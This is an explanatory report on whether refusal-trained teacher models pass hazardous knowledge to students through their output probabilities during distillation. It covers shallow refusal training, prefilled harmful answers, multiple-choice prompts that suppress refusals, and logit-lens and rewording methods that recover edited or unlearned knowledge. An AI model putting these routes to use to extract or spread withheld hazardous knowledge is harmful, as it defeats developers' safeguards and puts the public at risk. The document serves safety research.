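# Hazardous knowledge in the output probabilities of teacher models that refuse

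## What does it mean for a model that refuses to carry hazardous knowledge in its probabilities?

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, use it to build cheaper models that keep much of the larger model's ability. That ability can include knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, so developers usually train the large model to refuse requests for it. A refusal determines what the teacher writes, but some kinds of distillation copy the probabilities from which the teacher draws each word, and these may still carry an answer that the teacher never writes.

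### Logits, softmax and temperature

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and these are its output probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, a stage called pre-training. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. This minimizes the loss −log p(xₙ | x₍<ₙ₎), where xₙ is the true next token and x₍<ₙ₎ is the text before it. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind (Gemma Team, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025), has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so for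 each token it writes, it also assigns probabilities to about 262,000 others that users don't see.

The last layer of the network gives each token a raw score, the logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, the formula is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is normally 1. A higher T shrinks the differences between the logits before the exponential magnifies them, so unlikely tokens get a larger share of the probability.

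Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about baking, and someone asks it what makes bread rise. (Baking stands in for a dangerous subject, and the numbers are invented.) Three candidates for the first token of the reply are "I", which opens "I can't help with that", with a logit of 10; "Yeast", with 4; and "Granite", with −2. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.0006%, so a user almost always sees a refusal. Yet "Yeast" is about 400 times as probable as "Granite", and a reader couldn't learn that from the refusal. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become 79%, 18% and 4%. The right answer is now probable enough to matter in training, though it is only about four and a half times as probable as "Granite". Only measurement can show whether refusal training leaves real models with numbers like these, which is the subject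 of the next section.

### Dark knowledge

The idea of fitting a small model to a large one's predictions goes back to Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil (2006), and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its present form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A network trained to classify images learns to give the right class a high probability, but it also gives probabilities to all the wrong classes, and some of these are far larger than others. It may give a picture of a BMW only a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance of its being a carrot. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round, even though both have the same label. Probabilities so close to zero barely affect the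 training loss, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature while training the small model.

Researchers call this information dark knowledge, where "dark" means hidden rather than dangerous. Hinton used the phrase in talks, and it has become standard, though it does not appear in the 2015 paper. For instance, *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) uses it for the relative information about all classes that a single correct label omits.

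One of the experiments bears closely on refusals. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set, the images on which the student learns from the teacher. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of the errors occurred because the student's learned bias for the class "3" was too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, although its only information about 3s had come from the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

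So a student can learn a category that its training examples leave out. But this result is far from showing that the same would happen with a language model that refuses. The researchers chose the correction of 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, and without it the student missed 13% of the threes. Nobody had trained the teacher to avoid the answer "3". A 3 also shares strokes with a 2 and an 8, so pictures of those digits hold clues to its shape, while the text around a date or the name of a substance may hold no such clues.

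### Copying a teacher's text or copying its probabilities

Developers distil language models in two ways. In text distillation, the teacher writes replies and the student trains on them by next-token prediction. In logit distillation, the student trains to match the teacher's output probabilities at each position. Ghita, Desai and Boier, who compress models for financial classification at NVIDIA, call logit distillation the richer signal because it exposes the full distribution over the vocabulary (*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, 2026).

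The usual loss for logit distillation is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give a formula for it that comes, in shorter notation, to

$$\text{loss} = \tau^2 \cdot \text{average of} \; \sum_i p_i \,(\log p_i - \log q_i)$$

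Here τ is the temperature, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token i at that temperature. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the average over every position in the transfer text. The factor τ² keeps the strength of the training signal roughly constant as the temperature changes. The loss is zero only where the two distributions agree. Each term is multiplied by the teacher's probability, so the loss grows when the student gives almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the teacher. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions and mainly discourages the student from favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Developers often combine the KL loss with the ordinary next-token prediction loss, using a weight α between 0 and 1 to set the share of each.

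Like logit distillation, training on sampled replies minimises a forward KL divergence, but between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole replies, as the formulas in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) show. With unlimited samples, text distillation would therefore also convey the teacher's small probabilities, but samples are limited. In the baking example, logit distillation gives the student the 0.25% probability of "Yeast" every time. With text distillation, "Yeast" would open only about one reply in 400, so a developer who collects a few replies to each question and throws out those that break the rules will probably never see it.

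The second difference, which matters more for refusals, is that the transfer text in logit distillation need not come from the teacher. It may be web pages or the student's own writing, which the teacher scores token by token. A refusal is a reply to a request, and a web page about bread contains no request. Suppose a teacher refuses questions about baking. If the page reads "the dough rises because of the", the teacher may well still give "yeast" a high probability as the next token. A developer who wants to keep the student from learning about baking would have removed that page. The hard case is the remaining text on other subjects, where the teacher's probabilities might still contain traces of what it knows about baking.

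Which methods someone can use depends on their access to the model. Many commercial services do not expose their models' logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* notes, so outsiders mostly have to work with text. Developers have the full logits for their own models, and so does anyone who downloads a model with open weights.

### What a model knows, what it says and what its probabilities reveal

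Developers train models to refuse during post-training, which follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, some of which pair a dangerous request with a polite refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences scores the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes using both to "steer the model away from undesirable behavior". Both methods favor some replies over others, but neither is designed to delete knowledge, so the knowledge that would have produced a rejected reply can stay in the weights.

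People often conflate three things about a model that refuses. The first is the information in its weights that some procedure, such as an exam or brief further training, can turn into correct answers at a rate above chance. The second is its replies to ordinary requests. The third is the information its output probabilities reveal on any text someone feeds in, including text the model would never write.

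What a model knows, what it says and what its probabilities show can all differ. A model may know an answer and refuse to give it, which is called suppressed knowledge. A model that has lost its refusals can give a fluent but wrong recipe, so a drop in refusals is not by itself evidence of knowledge. Knowledge may also fail to show in the probabilities at a particular position, either because refusal training has made the right answer as unlikely as irrelevant tokens, or because the answer takes several steps of reasoning and no single token carries it. Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as the mapping it has learned from inputs to outputs. On that view, its probabilities over every possible input would contain all it knows, but a developer distils on only some inputs.

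### Refusing teachers in practice

The question matters in practice because at least some developers appear to distill from models that have already undergone refusal training. Google DeepMind used distillation to train all the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters. During pre-training, the team sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled those of the sampled tokens. The Gemma 3 report doesn't name the pre-training teacher, but it describes the post-training teacher as "a large IT teacher". IT stands for instruction-tuned, so this teacher had already been trained to follow instructions and, presumably, to refuse some of them. For post-training, the report cites a method in which the student generates text and the teacher scores each token, which requires the teacher's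 probabilities.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open model released in August 2026, is a second case. According to Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model*, Meta trained it largely by logit distillation from its bigger model Muse Spark, and later used distillation on the student's own writing. It is unclear from the article whether the teacher was the finished Muse Spark or an earlier version. Muse Glimmer and Gemma 3 are examples that He and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, give of the growing use of post-trained teachers. In their own experiments, they use instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, a fully open model family, to teach both randomly initialized students and students already trained on four trillion tokens.

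Other developers seem to use plain pre-trained teachers. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes running the training documents for Apertus, an open Swiss model family, through an 8-billion-parameter Apertus model and identifying the 256 highest of about 131,000 probabilities for each token. Judging by its name, that model was the version without instruction tuning. The cut-off also matters for teachers that refuse, because an answer the teacher withholds reaches the student only if it ranks among the 256. In the baking example, it would rank second.

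To keep a small model from learning about weapons, a developer can filter the subject out of its training data, and the Gemma Team did considerable safety filtering of this kind. But if the developer then distils from a teacher trained on unfiltered text, the small model could still learn about weapons from the teacher's probabilities. Most public concern has been about outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that malicious actors may copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures, and contrasts this with authorised distillation inside a company. Hazardous knowledge could leak through probabilities in authorised distillation too, without anyone intending it.

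The Gemma Team tested its models for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical risks, and concluded that the models had little of it. That is mildly reassuring about Gemma 3, but it doesn't show whether a teacher's probabilities leak hazardous knowledge, because the report gives no score for the teacher or for a student trained without a teacher.

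### How to tell a leak from what the student already knew

A common test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 3,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Because the test is public, its questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material but leave out the most sensitive details. Evaluators usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to the four answer letters. A refusing model then has no opportunity to refuse, so the score reflects its probabilities more than how it responds in conversation. WMDP is still a proxy, because picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it unaided, and a model can eliminate wrong options by common sense.

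That weakness matters here because distillation can raise general ability. In one comparison by He and colleagues, a student distilled with forward KL from a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 49.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 43.6% for a student trained on the same text without the teacher. The distilled student scored lower on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself (53.9% against 56.7%). A gain of a few points on WMDP could likewise come from getting better at multiple-choice exams.

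The question can be made precise by comparing two students. The teacher was pre-trained on text about a hazardous subject and then trained to refuse requests about it, and the developer has removed that subject from the transfer text. One student is trained on this text to match the teacher's output probabilities. An identical student, the control, is trained on the same text by next-token prediction alone. The question is then whether the distilled student has more knowledge of the hazardous subject than the control, and how much more. A further student, distilled from a teacher whose pre-training text never covered the subject, would show how much of any gap is general ability.

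Knowledge counts as leaked only if the student lacked it before distillation. An ordinary pre-trained model has been trained on much of the public web, so it may score well above chance (25%) on WMDP before it is used as a student. If it answers dangerous questions after distillation, it may have learned the answers from the teacher, or it may have already known them and become less likely to refuse.

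No one appears to have published this full comparison with a refusing teacher and a hazardous subject. Researchers have tested parts of it with ordinary facts, hidden behaviours, refusals, and teachers that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability or at least stop the model from showing it.

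## What does refusal training change in a model's output probabilities?

Refusal training changes a model's output probabilities most at the start of a reply and, in most models that researchers have measured, much less further in. Researchers measure the change by giving the same text to the base model, which has only been pre-trained, and to the refusing model that the developer made from it. They then compute the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities at each position. A value near zero means that refusal training barely changed the model's predictions at that position.

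### The first few tokens

The best-known comparison of this kind is in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). "Safety alignment" is the usual name for training a model to decline harmful requests. The researchers used two pairs of open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. The requests came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The Chat and IT models would hardly ever have answered these, so the researchers took the answers from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. For each position k in an answer, they gave both models in a pair the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to every possible next token.

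In both pairs, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Given only the request, the refusing model, unlike the base model, puts nearly all its probability on a refusal. Given the request and the first lines of a harmful answer, the refusing model's predictions were close to those of a model without refusal training.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and the Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. A base model can continue a refusal from such an opening without further training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its reply with a stock refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%. A developer can therefore get most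 of a model's visible safety by changing only the first few tokens of its replies.

A low KL divergence is weaker evidence about unlikely tokens than about likely ones. Suppose the base model opens its reply with "I" 5% of the time and the refusing model does so 99% of the time. That change alone gives a KL divergence of about 2.9. Now suppose that, at some later position, refusal training makes a token a thousand times less likely, cutting its probability from one in a thousand to one in a million. The KL divergence there is only about 0.001. The result therefore shows that the tokens a base model considers likely in the middle of a hazardous answer stay likely after refusal training, but not that the small probabilities, where the dark knowledge is, stayed the same.

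### Why training stops near the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, who don't naturally start answering a dangerous question and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies the model generates itself. Once the model begins nearly every reply to a dangerous question with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the middle of a hazardous answer, so the reward almost never penalizes it.

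Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation that would apply even if the data did contain hazardous answers. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. In the strict form, beyond some position the base model gives the token that actually follows a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.

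The gradient of the next-token loss raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the opening "I" a probability of 5%, this factor is 0.95. Once the text reads "I can't help with", the base model may already give "that" a probability of 99%, and the factor is 0.01. Almost all the learning therefore happens at the start of the refusal.

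Lyu and colleagues call refusal training shallow if it meets two conditions. At the first few positions of a reply, the trained model's probabilities must closely match the training data. Beyond some later position, they must stay close to the base model's. The researchers assume the first condition and derive the second. They show that, under autoregressive consistency, the gradient of the probabilities at late positions is at most a constant times √(2ε), so the early positions supply most of the gradient of the loss. This holds both for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Even when the rejected reply is a hazardous answer, its later tokens get only a weak training signal, because the base model already continues hazardous answers as confidently as refusals. A further theorem extends the result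 to many training steps if the steps are small enough.

Lyu and colleagues measured how well the assumption fits the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each came with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far from 1. They describe this as a soft version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many words could follow. But when ε is 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound no longer forces late gradients to be small. The proof also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It is a good argument for why ordinary refusal training tends to be shallow, but it doesn't rule out training that goes deeper.

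### How far the finding holds for newer models

Qi and colleagues showed that refusal training can also change probabilities deeper into a reply. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which the reply starts as a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. Afterwards, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions in harmful answers. In tests that got past the opening refusal, the original model gave harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained one in 3% to 5%. Retraining slightly lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

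For models trained in the usual way, later evidence mostly agrees with the 2024 result. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compares the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counts the tokens that are more likely under the base model than under the refusing model. The counts are higher in harmful contexts than in harmless ones at every position, and they decline over the reply, as expected if the training is shallow. Most of these tokens are punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens, and few are harmful in themselves. Instruction tuning also changes a model's style, and in all such comparisons the KL divergence can't separate that change from the effect of refusal training. The two models also come from different Llama releases, which may account for part of the difference.

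*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses a similar comparison between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version to find the tokens on which refusals depend. It compares the two models on the tuned model's own replies to harmful questions, so it finds tokens that training made more likely but can't show how training changed the probability of the withheld answer.

Newer models often write out some reasoning before they reply, which gives refusal training more text to act on. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent and state a decision to comply or refuse before replying. They then computed the KL divergence between each trained model and its version before this training, given the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually disappeared in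 the reply, so the training changed output probabilities beyond the first few tokens. Both versions had already been instruction-tuned, so this result concerns only the extra training. Ma and colleagues still describe the refusal training of current models as shallow, citing the 2024 measurements.

Training can also target the whole output. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for four things: a safety assessment in the reasoning, no harmful content in the reasoning or answer, consistency between the two, and useful advice in the reply. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and adversarial requests, the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model rose from 53.2% to 98.4%. Behavioural tests like this can't show at which positions the probabilities changed.

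Before training in their largest experiment, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, gave a safe final answer to 94.6% of the prompts in the Beyond Safe Answer benchmark, but its reasoning passed the benchmark's safety check on only 38%. Training raised the pass rate for reasoning to 73%. A teacher's reasoning may thus contain material that its final answer leaves out, and a developer who includes reasoning in the transfer text would include that material too.

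The 2024 finding therefore still describes ordinary refusal training in open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, though it no longer held for Llama-2-7B-Chat after Qi and colleagues trained it to refuse deeper into the text. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models, because the comparison requires both the base model and its full output probabilities. A high KL divergence late in an answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. If the refusing model gives 90% probability to a token that resumes the refusal, the divergence will be large even if the correct next token of the answer ranks second, as "Yeast" did in the baking example. Evidence from the model's internal layers, which the next section covers, can help show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but ranks a refusal higher.

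### Long answers and one-token answers

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. In the notation of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), slightly shortened, with t tokens in the prompt and T in all, this is

$$p(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = \prod_{\tau=t}^{T-1} p(x_{\tau+1} \mid x_{1:\tau})$$

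One very small token probability makes the probability of the whole answer very small. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leaves the probability of every later token at one. The model would never give the answer on its own, but it would complete it perfectly if given the first token. In reality, softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the first token's probability is small but positive.

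Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 20% to the first token of a 20-token explanation of why bread rises, and 90% to each of the other 19 tokens. The whole explanation then has a probability of about 2.7%. If shallow refusal training lowers the first token's probability to 0.25% and leaves the others unchanged, the whole explanation becomes 80 times less likely, at about 0.034%. A developer who runs this explanation through the teacher as transfer text will still get the base model's probabilities at 19 of the 20 positions.

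Deep refusal training could make the answer equally rare by lowering each of the 20 probabilities by a factor of about 1.25, so that 90% becomes 72%. Someone who knows only that the answer became 80 times less likely can't tell which of the two happened. The difference is large for logit distillation, because the student trains on the probability at each position and never on the product.

When the direct answer to a question is a single token, such as a name or a year, the opening is the whole answer, so refusal training has its full effect on it. Whether the knowledge is still visible then depends on where the correct token ranks among those the model didn't choose. When the same fact occurs in the middle of a text, as on the web page about bread, the measurements above suggest that refusal training has changed its probability much less. This is an inference, because Qi and colleagues measured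 answers to requests, not ordinary prose.

The first token of a longer answer usually reveals little about the subject. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) collected tens of thousands of replies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to questions about hazardous subjects. Of the replies that weren't refusals, 31% began with "The" and 28% with "To". Of the refusals, 99.5% began with "I". The probabilities at the first position of a long answer therefore mostly reflect how likely the model is to answer rather than refuse. The baking example is unusual because "Yeast" both opens the reply and answers the question.

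### Why a refusing model can score well on WMDP

Multiple-choice tests reduce a long answer to a single token. The letter itself is harmless, so a model that would refuse the question in conversation may still reveal its knowledge of the answer by choosing the correct letter.

Epifantsev and colleagues tested this on all 3,668 questions of WMDP with two refusing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used each question in its usual multiple-choice form and as an open question, without the options and reworded where necessary. They sampled ten replies to every open question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I cannot". In the multiple-choice form, they counted a refusal whenever the most probable token in the whole vocabulary wasn't one of the four answer letters.

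Both models refused the multiple-choice questions very rarely, if at all, even when they refused the open versions most of the time. Accuracy was about the same on questions the models often refused and ones they never refused, and in several subjects it was as high or higher on the often-refused ones. The number of refusals had no statistically significant correlation with correct answers. This is good evidence that refusal training didn't selectively remove the knowledge behind the refused questions, at least as far as four-option questions can measure it.

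The result is limited, though, because most open WMDP questions didn't trigger a refusal. By their counts, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%, so the comparison rests on few questions, especially for Qwen. The probabilities also depend on the prompt's wording. On the questions that Llama usually refused but answered correctly in the exam, "I" had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and the options. When the prompt also told the model to reply with only a letter, as is usual in such tests, the probability of "I" fell to about 0.05 and that of the correct letter rose to about 0.75.

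If a model gives 95% probability to "I" (the start of a refusal), 3% to "B" and 0.5% to each of the other three answer letters, an evaluator who compares only the four letters records B. This score directly measures the small probabilities under a refusal, and in that respect it is the closest thing to a standard test of dark knowledge in a refusing model.

Comparing the WMDP scores of a base model and its refusing version would be a more direct test of what refusal training does to those scores. Hardly anyone seems to have published both scores. The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because instruction tuning makes a model better at taking tests. Epifantsev and colleagues cite work by Góral and colleagues (2025), in which models with alignment training tended to choose one of the options even when all of them were wrong, while base models declined more often.

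Refusal training that targets the multiple-choice format can lower a model's multiple-choice scores. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) evaluates several ways of making instruction-tuned models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, refuse questions about hazardous biology. Its main safety measure is the share of the original model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP that is lost. If accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, the measure is 0.5, whether the model now refuses half the questions it used to get right or answers them wrongly. The evaluation therefore also compares how often the model refuses hazardous and harmless questions. Without a count of refusals, a drop in WMDP score is weak evidence that the model has lost knowledge.

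### Answers too rare to sample

Anyone with access to a model's logits can calculate the exact probability of a particular sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. It is much harder to calculate the probability that the model will explain, in any wording, why bread rises, because there are far too many wordings to add up. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, could write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts.

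The simplest way to estimate how often a model answers a question is to sample many replies and count the ones that answer it. This soon becomes impractical with a model that refuses. If one reply in ten million answers the question, an estimate accurate to about 10% needs around a hundred such replies, which takes around a billion samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as the range of probabilities where plain sampling is infeasible.

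Importance sampling gets around this by sampling from a different model, q, which produces the rare kind of reply more often, and then correcting for the difference. If p is the original model and Φ(y) is 1 when a reply y belongs to the rare kind and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\Phi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\Phi(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

where μ is the probability of interest. Suppose that q gives a certain explanation of bread a probability of 1% and the original model gives it one in ten million. Each time it turns up in a sample from q, it counts as 0.00001 of a reply. The average over all the samples is then an estimate for the original model. The weak point is the choice of q. If q hardly ever produces a wording that the original model does produce now and then, most estimates come out too low, and a rare sample with an enormous weight occasionally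 throws one far too high.

Yang and colleagues obtain q by changing the weights of the original model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and on a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For events below 10⁻⁷ in their most verifiable setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the training of q. The estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token, and a hazardous explanation is much more complex to detect.

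*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful replies themselves and uses a second model to judge which replies are harmful. According to Yang and colleagues, this approach needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful replies with a probability of around 10⁻⁴. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a second one. They use signals from the model's internal layers to periodically shift sampling to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

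These estimates matter most for text distillation. If the teacher answers a question once in ten million replies, a developer who samples a million replies to it has about a 10% chance of collecting at least one answer. The methods don't measure whether the rare answer is correct, so a teacher could give harmful replies at a measurable rate and still have little hazardous knowledge.

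## What do studies of a model's internal layers find beneath a refusal?

Researchers who examine the internal layers of models that refuse often find traces of the withheld answers. But their tools can miss knowledge that other tests later recover, so finding no trace is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model is a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it has a hidden state, which is a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by its output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits.

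The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer. A researcher takes the hidden state after, say, layer 15 of 28, skips the remaining layers, applies the usual rescaling and output matrix, and reads off the most probable tokens. In symbols,

$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, W is the output matrix, and D⁽ˡ⁾ contains the probabilities the model would give if it stopped at that layer. The technique comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. Applied to every layer in turn, it shows how a prediction develops. In a model that refuses questions about baking, "Yeast" might be the top token at layer 18 and "I" the top token at layer 25. This would suggest that the later layers had replaced the answer with a refusal.

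The words of a refusal seem to appear in the late layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applies the lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". At the point where the model wrote "sorry", that word first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 in every case. The decision to refuse may occur at a different layer, since the lens shows only when a particular word becomes the top prediction.

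The logit lens has a known weakness. Training fits the output matrix to the last layer's hidden state, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently, in which case the lens returns nonsense even when the layer holds a sensible prediction. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one GPT-Neo example, it gave no interpretable prediction before layer 21. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix A and a vector b that translate the hidden state into the form the output matrix expects:

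$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

They train A and b to bring these probabilities close to the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicted text substantially better than the logit lens and came closer to the final output. Both lenses are based on the idea that each layer updates a provisional guess at the next token, an idea that *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains briefly.

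With a refusing model, training the correction on text that includes refused requests teaches it to predict the refusal, which may hide the answer the researcher is looking for. The experiments below on edited, unlearned and secret-keeping models all use the plain logit lens.

### Facts that researchers had edited out

Model editing changes a few of a model's weight matrices so that it stops giving a particular answer. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether this deletes the fact or only hides it. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and took about a thousand facts from two datasets, all facts that the model knew and could state in a single token. They edited one fact at a time, using two standard methods, ROME and MEMIT, to make the model reply "dummy" instead of the correct answer. They then applied the logit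 lens to several layers, collected up to 20 candidate answers, and checked whether the answer they had tried to delete was among them.

After ROME edits, the deleted answer was among the 20 candidates for 38% of the facts in the first dataset. After MEMIT edits, it was among them for 89% of the facts in the second. In many cases, the answer ranked high in the middle layers but had disappeared by the last one.

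Allowing 20 candidates is generous, because when the answer is a European country, for example, a list of 20 likely tokens may well include it even if the model no longer connects it with the question. Patil and colleagues also report an 18% success rate with a single candidate, which is harder to explain as guessing.

The researchers then tried deleting facts from the middle layers as well, by training the model to spread its lens probabilities as evenly as possible over the vocabulary. With ROME on the first dataset, this lowered the best lens-based recovery rate from 38% to 2.4%. With MEMIT, the lens still recovered between 34% and 39% of the facts. With either method, the extra deletion did little against a simpler test, in which the researchers reworded the question and sampled the model's ordinary replies. With ROME, this test recovered 29% of the facts before the extra deletion and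 28% after it.

The rewording result is more relevant to distillation than the lens results, because it comes from ordinary replies, which are sampled from the final output probabilities. An edit can hide a fact under one wording but leave it in those probabilities under another, and varied transfer text might include both wordings.

### Hazardous knowledge after unlearning and refusal training

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test on a hazardous subject. It compares three ways of suppressing hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model. RMU, an unlearning method, adds noise to the hidden states when the text concerns the hazardous subject. NPO, another unlearning method, trains the model to make the correct answers less likely, with a second loss to protect its general ability. Refusal training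 by direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches the model to prefer a stock refusal to the correct answer. GPT-4 wrote the questions for NPO and DPO from a collection of scientific papers on the subject.

The researchers then measured accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, first in the usual way and then with the logit lens. With the lens, they read the scores of the letters A to D at every layer and reported the most accurate layer. They also tried four other ways of recovering the knowledge.

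| Training | Usual score | Logit lens, best layer | Best of four other recovery tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 66.2% | not applicable |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

All three methods brought the usual score close to chance. The lens found the most knowledge in the refusal-trained model, where it recovered over half of the lost accuracy according to the table. The paper's text gives a higher accuracy than the table, 56%. All the lens figures are slightly optimistic because the best layer was picked by its score on the test itself.

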